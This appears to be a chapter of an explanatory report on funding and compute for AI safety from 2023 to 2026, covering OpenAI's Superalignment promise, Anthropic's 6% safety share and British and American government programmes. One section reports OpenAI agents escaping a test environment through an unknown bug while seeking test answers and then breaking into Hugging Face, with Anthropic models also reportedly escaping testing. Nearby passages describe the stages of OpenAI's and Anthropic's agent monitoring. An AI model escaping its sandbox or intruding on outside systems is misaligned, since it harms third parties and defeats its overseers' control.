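Some critics think that AI safety researchers have far too much funding. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media and has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By her count, they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

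Her total is higher than the LessWrong dataset's $415 million from donors, or about $540 million with Open Philanthropy's missing grants added. One gift could explain most of the difference. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency reportedly worth about $665 million, and the dataset records only $39 million in grants from the institute. A tally of donations would include the whole gift, but researchers have received only the part that the institute has passed on.

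The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group in the United States, published a much larger estimate. *New York Post* coverage, quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* on the technology blog Pixel Envy, reported that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Pixel Envy called the *Post* article deceptive, with good reason. The $37.8 billion is identical to Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's founders had pledged to charity of every kind. Donors' recorded grants to AI safety are far below $5.9 billion, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health. The Bull Moose report's figure of $611 million for political candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations is more relevant, though it combines research with election spending.

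Even the $1 billion is small next to capability spending, which Tuna put at hundreds of billions of dollars. But a modest sum can have a large effect on public debate if it pays for most of the groups on one side, so the comparison does not fully answer the critics. Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors support a large part of the field, and a policymaker who hears the same warning from ten organisations should know if they share a funder. Sacks's conclusion, however, needs evidence that the spending changed what people think. People could also distrust AI because of their own experience with it, or because the heads of AI companies keep warning them about it.

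Some people who want more safety work also worry about too much funding. In *The Flood*, Leicht warned in July 2026 that newly rich AI employees would find only a handful of safety advocacy groups in Washington, most of which used similar tactics and had strong reasons to protect their position. He argued that putting too much money through so few organisations could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject. He wants donors to build a wider range of groups before the money arrives, including some that can work with candidates across the political spectrum.

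## Computing power for safety research inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Donors cannot buy access to a company's unreleased models, so research on the most capable systems happens largely inside the companies that build them. The most detailed evidence about individual decisions comes from OpenAI, where senior executives decided how much compute each research team received. Safety researchers there depended on managers who had a competing programme to run, as reactor safety engineers had depended on Milton Shaw.

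### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that existing methods, such as training from human feedback, rely on people to judge what a system does, and that people could not reliably judge a system far more intelligent than they are.

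They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and to use vast amounts of compute to multiply its efforts. They wanted to train it using other AI systems that would help people evaluate work too difficult to judge unaided. They would check it by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. They would also test their methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and seeing whether the methods detected the misalignment. All of this involves training and running large models, so even a team with good ideas could not get far with few processors.

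OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the announcement, it added that it would use the compute "over the next four years" and expected many teams to contribute. It did not give a schedule or explain how anyone would measure the 20%. The announcement also advertised jobs, partly to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and the promised compute gave them a good reason to apply.

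Some accounts described the promise as simpler and larger than it was. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI would dedicate a fifth of the compute it had "secured over the next four years", a phrase that could include processors it had not yet bought.

### What the 20% could mean

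The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they do not specify how much of it the team would get each year. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never explained this to them. The promise could have meant either 20% or 5% in each of the four years. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

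To see how much the reading matters, suppose that the compute secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, and that OpenAI's total then tripled every year. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. (Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks the industry.)

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of all compute |
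|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 0.5% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The more generous of the readings that fit the announcement would give the team 20% of the July 2023 amount every year. Even then, the team would have less than 1% of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year, because the company is growing so fast.

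Postponing most of the compute until the fourth year would have suited the research plan, which needed the most compute once the automated researcher existed. The team would still have needed enough for earlier experiments. If OpenAI had been following such a schedule, it had every reason to tell the people planning the research.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI budgeted compute by team and reassessed the budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra processors, known internally as "flex" compute, for new projects. Half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team received far less than 20% through the regular budget, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.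 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a more powerful one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had prevented the team from trying its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never resumed work at the company, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. Five sources said the team had more difficulty getting compute after these events, and Kahn's sources said it had lost the only member with enough influence to secure its allocation. Another source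 said the shortage had existed from the start.

If that source is right, the team was short of compute even while the company's chief scientist was leading it, but if the other five are right, its compute depended on one person's standing with the chief executive. In either case, a reserved compute budget would have served the team better than a powerful advocate.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than eleven months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. At least six safety researchers from other teams had left in the preceding months.

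Kahn's anonymous sources agreed on the main point, and Leike said much the same under his own name, though some of the sources may have had grievances. OpenAI's separation agreements at the time let the company take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, so speaking to a reporter carried a financial risk. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by thanking him and promising to keep raising the standard of safety work. They wanted to rely more on testing models in development than on theoretical approaches to future ones, and a company has to do much of that testing anyway before it can sell a model.

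The refused requests are good evidence of competition for processors, but Kahn's sources did not identify the jobs that ran instead, which could have been for products, training runs or other research. The sources also did not say exactly how much the team received. A team that got 5% of the July 2023 amount could truthfully say that it had received nothing close to 20%. The article therefore shows that OpenAI failed to deliver 20% in the first year, but not that it broke the promise under interpretations that required less computing power.

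### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In the summer of 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise of compute for AI safety. The company replied by letter that it was keeping its commitment to devote at least 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It wrote that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team.

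The announcement supports part of this answer, since OpenAI did say in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, a narrower subject than AI safety, and had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. Under the letter's definition, testing ChatGPT for misuse could count towards the 20%, although OpenAI was already doing such work and could hardly have sold the product without it.

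A broader definition makes the promise easier to keep. For example, if work on current products already used compute equal to 12% of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI could meet the target by adding another 8%, whereas the narrower promise would require the full 20% for research on superintelligence. If the original four-year period still applies, the deadline is July 2027, so nobody can yet say that the company has missed it. To check whether OpenAI has kept the promise, an auditor would need a record of the compute secured by July 2023 and a list of every job that OpenAI counts towards the total.

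### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development compute that went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. The share was 6% between 13 and 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

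Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which journalists interpreted in three ways. Soni, in the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, took it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, as did Infobae and Business Today, the latter in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all research compute.

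The figures most likely mean that safety took 6% of all research compute and 12% of the part that AI agents directed. Bloomberg's description does not fit Anthropic's own scheme, which measures the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute separately. The 6% is about research, which is a different activity from monitoring agents. The EconoTimes version is harder to rule out on the numbers alone, but it appeared more than five weeks later and conflicts with three other reports.

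If so, safety researchers at Anthropic were delegating more to AI than their colleagues were. Suppose agents directed 20 of every 100 units of research compute. Safety research would have used 6 of the 100 units, and agents would have directed 2.4 of those 6 (12% of 20). Agents would therefore have directed 40% of safety's compute, compared with 20% of all research compute. The first percentage would be double the second whatever the agents' actual share was.

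Anthropic's 6% is hard to compare with other figures, partly because it covers only one week. It also excludes the compute that serves customers, whereas OpenAI's 20% referred to compute secured for any purpose. Safety's share of all the compute Anthropic runs must therefore be lower than 6%. Soni also reported that Anthropic classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally, so training from human feedback might well count as capability research.

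Anthropic also pointed out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today. A careful study of one model's behaviour may need only a few processors and several months of a good researcher's time, so safety research's 6% share of compute does not measure its share of the effort. But this defence will weaken as AI does more of the research, because a safety team's output will depend more on how many agents it can run. By August, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. The Superalignment team had hoped to turn compute into alignment research in roughly this way.

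### A small share of a fast-growing total

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Annualised, the 2026 figure is about ninety times the 2023 total.

Anthropic's spending on computing power for safety research has almost certainly risen a great deal since 2023. Its computing power that year, not all of which went to safety, cost $433 million, or about 1.1% of what it spends now. If AI research accounts for at least a fifth of current spending, devoting 6% of that share to safety would come to more than $433 million a year. If research accounts for half, the figure is about $1.2 billion a year, and Anthropic would be spending more on computing power for safety research than the "hundreds of millions" that, by Hazell's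 estimate, grantmakers direct to the whole field.

Safety research looks much weaker when compared with capability research. In that July week, Anthropic used nearly sixteen times as much compute on the rest of its AI research as on safety research. Without an earlier figure calculated in the same way, nobody outside the company can tell whether this ratio has improved or worsened.

When a company's computing power quadruples each year, executives can more easily avoid choosing between teams, because they can give every team more than it had the year before. That growth may not last. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and suggested that leading companies could capture a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how fast manufacturers can make new chips. If a company's total compute grows slowly,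 its safety team can expand quickly only by taking processors from other teams.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reported that the agents exploited a previously unknown bug to escape the test environment as they tried to find the answers to the test. They then got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

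On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its models used during training and restored it with restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both developments as reasons for new safeguards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were waiting for more secure computers.

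The pause moved computing power between model classes more than it reduced total use. In the week after the restrictions on Astra, the processors allocated to models of its class fell by 59.2%, and those allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The total would have stayed the same if Astra-class models had previously used about 22.5% of the allocated processors, and fallen if they had used more. These figures do not show how much of the freed computing power, if any, went to safety research.

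A company can move processors quickly when its leaders want to. In 2026, OpenAI took more than half of the allocation away from its most advanced models within a week, whereas its Superalignment team had earlier spent months asking for smaller amounts. The company had far more compute by 2026, which made the move easier, but the contrast suggests that the earlier refusals reflected priorities more than technical obstacles.

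The interruption was also fairly short. OpenAI began rolling out Astra in early September, less than a month after the warning, and rated it a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A few weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown.

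The new security rules disrupted safety research along with other work, because safety researchers need to run the same models. This time, safety research had priority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secured computers first. This reduced the delay but did not give safety researchers a larger budget.

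### What the monitoring costs

The more lasting change was in how much OpenAI watches its own models. It had already monitored its riskiest internal uses and its most advanced reinforcement learning. After the break-in it extended the system to more of the work in which models use tools, such as running code or browsing the internet. The system works in stages:

1. Small programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step.
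2. If something looks wrong, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read, and the full sequence of events. They look for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to get around safeguards.
3. The system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up.
4. Staff who receive a serious alert have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

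OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning as well as when customers use a product. The figure resembles the 2023 promise, but it is a percentage of monitored inference, not of the company's total compute. If a company used 100 units of compute, 30 of them for monitored inference, the monitors would add 6 units, or about 5.7% of the new total of 106. The actual percentage also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers, so it has to pay for monitoring from its own budget.

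Spending on monitoring therefore rose soon after a scare, which fits the idea that money for safety arrives late. OpenAI had written in 2023, three years before its agents attacked another company, that it had no way to prevent a superintelligent AI from going rogue. The case fits imperfectly, because that warning was about future systems much smarter than people, and because OpenAI was already doing some monitoring before July 2026. But the company acted far faster than the Atomic Energy Commission had, partly because it could reassign processors without waiting for budget approval.

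### Why monitoring is not safety research

Monitoring is meant to catch models that are misbehaving now, while safety research is meant to explain why models misbehave or find ways to train them not to. The two respond differently to money and growth, even though they depend on each other. Better research can produce better monitors, and the incidents that monitors catch give researchers something to study.

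The compute used for monitoring rises with the amount of work that models do. If OpenAI's monitored agents do three times as much work next year, and the overhead stays at 20%, the monitors will use three times as much compute without anyone asking for it. Compute for safety research doesn't rise automatically with capability, because someone has to request it and someone else can refuse.

A company that cared only about sales would also pay for much of this monitoring, because agents that break into other businesses can expose their developer to lawsuits and drive customers away. The delay to OpenAI's largest training run is somewhat better evidence of what the company would give up for safety, because OpenAI lost time against its competitors. But the delay also served OpenAI's own interests by protecting its computers from its models.

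Anthropic described its monitoring by counting decisions, so its figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's 20%, which measured compute. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

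Counting monitoring along with research can make a safety budget look much larger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) use invented figures to show how a company might report its compute. Capability research takes 64% of the total, other research 4%, and safeguard classifiers another 4%. If all of the other research is about safety, the company could truthfully say that safety research takes 4% of its total compute, or nearly 6% of its research compute. If it also counted the classifiers, it could say that safety takes 8% of its total compute.

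### What companies disclose

Soni described Anthropic's report as one of the most detailed public accounts of how a leading company develops AI. OpenAI has published the cost of its monitoring and the movement of processors away from Astra, but neither shows what share of its computing power goes to safety research. In September it also promised to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases.

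Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers. It estimates from outside how much computing power leading developers rent or use. These totals help track growth, but only a company's own records can show how it divides its compute between safety and capability.

Anthropic suggested that other companies could regularly publish the same measurements, but acknowledged that the industry has no standard method. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for regular reports from every leading company, with outside auditors and preferably government support. He argues that almost any limit on AI research would need this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored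 processors.

An auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, warn that companies might reframe their work to keep it out of the capability total. They propose counting doubtful cases as capability research, because mislabelling harmless work does less damage than letting capability work pass as safety. They would also disregard anything that uses very little compute. They consider counting everything an AI company does as capability research, which would be simple and hard to cheat, but would give the company no reason to put more of its compute into safety.

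Anthropic's rule for work that serves both purposes equally is similarly cautious, but Anthropic itself decides which projects fit that description. Managers will be more tempted to relabel projects if governments or companies set a minimum share of computing power for safety research, because a manager who is short of the target could meet it by renaming a project. An auditor would then need to check what each computing job did, since its name and the team that ran it would be weak evidence.

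## Government programmes for AI safety, 2023 to 2026

AI companies decide what to publish about their safety work, but governments have less choice because legislatures vote on their budgets and auditors check their accounts. Even so, the records of four British and American programmes vary a lot in quality.

| Programme | Announced | Known spending or awards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
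| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million in 2023, £240 million for 2026–30, then another £120 million | Yearly allocations only | Growing again, on paper |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Yearly allocations only | A House committee has backed $20 million a year |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million in 2023 | $10.9 million in grants | Closed to applications |
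| UK Safeguarded AI | £59 million, mid-2024 to the end of 2027 | At most £16.9 million by March 2026 | Running with a new plan |

British financial years start in April. American fiscal years start in October of the year before, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

### The British institute's budget

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities and studies ways to make them safer. Ministers were responding to what the new models could do and to researchers' warnings about later ones, not to a major AI accident. This is therefore a fairly good example of excitement about AI raising safety funding.

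According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute's next big settlement came in 2025, when it received £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan also paid for public AI computers and support for British AI companies.

The £240 million was closer to a freeze than an expansion. It covers the four years from April 2026, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute, later published the yearly amounts. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut in 2026–27. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will buy what £55 million bought in 2025–26. Over the same period, DSIT planned to more than double the budget of the research agency ARIA, from £184 million to £400 million.

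DSIT warned that these figures might not match what it eventually spent. They are hard to check because the institute is part of the department and has no accounts of its own. A chart of DSIT's 2025–26 spending shows £152 million for ARIA but no separate figure for the institute (DSIT, 2026).

In October 2026, a year after the government published the flat budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. The Treasury did not say over how many years it would pay this money, though it specified three years for a smaller sum in the same announcement. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the £120 million would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the institute got it all in one year, its budget would triple and then fall back.

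The extra funding looks like a response to alarm over AI security incidents. Between the two announcements, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Two days before the Treasury's announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the PHP programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives these events as background to the decision. Ministers were also under pressure from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute in its own submission to the Treasury, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

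The institute also funds outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million helped bring the fund to about £27 million, and the institute announced grants to about 60 projects. Part of the fund is foreign and company money, so not all of it is British public spending.

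Under this arrangement, companies whose models the institute tests also help pay for its grants. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund. There is little sign so far that this has made the testing less rigorous. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents about their 2026 models, both listed several vulnerabilities the institute had found. These lists are only partly reassuring, since the companies wrote them and could have left things out.

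### The American institute's $10 million

The United States created an AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, described the centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

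The change of name had no visible effect on the budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Its funding stayed flat as excitement about AI grew and a less sympathetic administration took over, though inflation slightly reduced its value each year.

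The wording of the 2026 budget was also less firm for CAISI, which tests the most advanced models, than for the rest of NIST's AI work. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million through CAISI.

NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that funding for its laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, although ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed the same budget as a major increase for the agency. NIST's main research account grew by $392 million only because it included $405.3 million for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. For fiscal 2027, President Trump requested about $800 million for all of NIST, a cut of more than half, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress had rejected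 a similar request the year before.

However, in an April 2026 letter, some members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI, including interpretability, testing and security. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in an annual budget.

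Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year. He proposed an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because he could not yet tell exactly what the centre would require. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. At a hearing in July, Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before, as proof that the centre's work was urgent. He had proposed the $100 million a month earlier, so the attack cannot have been his original reason for wanting more money.

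Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources. He said that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector. A larger budget would therefore help most if the centre could spend it on competitive salaries.

Transformer reports Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding gap is even wider in the published budgets, since Britain's £60 million is roughly $80 million.

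### A closed programme at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, opened a smaller programme in February 2023. It offered $20 million in total, according to HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals, due in May 2023 and January 2024, to design systems that learn from data but stay safe in extreme conditions, and to monitor them for unexpected behaviour. Applicants had to define safety precisely. According to HigherGov, any claim that a system met the definition needed rigorous evidence from analysis, backed by experiments or mathematical proof.

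The programme opened three months after ChatGPT's release, following a year of negotiation, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post announcing the call. The talks must therefore have started well before the release, so ChatGPT did not prompt the programme.

Private donors had more influence on the programme. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was also a partner. If the $20 million included that grant, taxpayers provided at most three-quarters of it. Such a donor can bring public money and a public agency's reviewers to a neglected subject, though the agency may lose interest when the donor does.

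NSF announced awards of $10.9 million out of a planned $20 million. It is unclear how much of the rest it awarded after the January 2024 deadline. NSF has since archived the programme's page, but this may be because the call, which had a fixed sum and two deadlines, had ended, rather than because anyone cut the programme.

Trump's proposed cuts to NSF might help explain why the programme did not reopen, but they cannot explain why applications closed, since the last deadline came a year before he returned to office. He requested $3.9 billion for the agency for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. Spending the programme's whole $20 million in that one year would have used about 0.2% of NSF's budget. There is too little evidence to say whether excitement about AI affected the programme after 2023.

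### ARIA changes its plan because AI improved too fast

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky research that other public bodies might avoid. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 with an unusual aim. Most safety researchers test an AI system and try to find out how it behaves. ARIA wanted mathematical guarantees about what a system would do, through a "gatekeeper" that would work roughly like this:

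1. People and AI systems build a mathematical model of something in the world, such as an electricity grid.
2. People specify what counts as safe, for example by setting an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that its proposal meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper allows the proposal only if the proof is valid.

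Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people can check the proof instead of trusting the AI system that produced it. They still have to trust the specification and the model of the grid, because relying on a valid proof about an inaccurate model could lead to a blackout.

The original plan included £18 million for machine learning, to develop AI systems that could use these tools. In April 2025 ARIA was planning to give the whole sum to one organisation, and required it to be a non-profit with strong governance and security (ARIA, 2025). It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

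ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the final applications were due. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

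ARIA kept the £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, in the programme and moved it to the mathematical tools. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports this in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026. She also gives a second reason for the new direction. The first plan had aimed to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA hopes that AI agents will write important software together with proofs that it is secure.

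Progress by AI companies made part of ARIA's safety programme look redundant, so ARIA moved the £18 million meant for that part to work that the companies seemed less likely to do. This was not crowding out, because no capability programme took the money. Excitement about AI did not raise the programme's budget either, which is still £59 million. Many government programmes would have awarded the grant anyway, so ARIA deserves some credit for not doing so.

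One drawback of the decision is that the cancelled grant would have given a non-profit its own ability to build such systems, whereas the revised programme depends more on models that companies control. The proof checker limits how far anyone must trust those models, but Ammann accepts that their usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The tools may also help capability research. Dalrymple expected leading AI companies to train new models on tasks made with the toolkit, which would make the models better at formal reasoning. He thought this would benefit both sides, since better models would make the tools more useful.

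ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives actual spending, which is rarely available for AI safety programmes. Safeguarded AI came under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI". ARIA's work on cheaper and more efficient AI hardware, "Nature Computes Better", counts as capability research.

| | 2024–25 (£ million) | 2025–26 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics for Safe AI | 2.3 | 14.6 |
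| Nature Computes Better | 6.5 | 23.1 |
| All research and development | 16.5 | 128.5 |
| Mathematics for Safe AI's share | 14% | 11% |

ARIA's spending on AI safety grew more than sixfold, but safety's share of its research spending fell because ARIA was a new agency whose other programmes, on subjects such as robots, plants and the climate, were also starting to spend. Safety spending rose relative to spending on AI hardware, from 36p for every pound spent on hardware in the first year to 63p in the second. This rise may not last, because in February 2026 ARIA announced another £50 million for a laboratory where start-ups can test new AI hardware.

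Safeguarded AI has also been slow to spend. Even if all the spending listed under its heading went to the programme, it had used only £16.9 million of its £59 million by the end of March 2026, with 21 months left. ARIA would have to spend about £2 million a month to use the rest in time, up from £1.2 million a month in 2025–26. In May 2026 it had still not allocated some of the money for applications. It has since opened a rolling call for cybersecurity projects, but it may make no awards in some rounds, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

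### What the new names changed

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. When the British one became the AI Security Institute that February, ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not work on bias or free speech. The reasons for funding it changed too. DSIT (2025) justified the first grants under the new name by saying they would increase public confidence, economic growth and the adoption of AI.

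The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report. It had published a report on trends in advanced AI and maintained Inspect, a free platform that others use for their own tests. Five months after dropping the word "safety", it also launched the Alignment Project, a large grant programme on one of the most central subjects in AI safety. The institute was therefore growing and adding new work as well as relabelling what it already did.

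Security has still become more prominent. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the director wrote that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. Any director would be expected to write this, so the grants and test results are better evidence.

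In the American case, the new name came with a clearer change of purpose. NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI:

- the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- strategic competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

None of these mentions the danger that people might lose control of an AI system. Yet two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing and researching advanced models as it had under President Biden. Obernolte also said the centre had kept many of its functions, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback.

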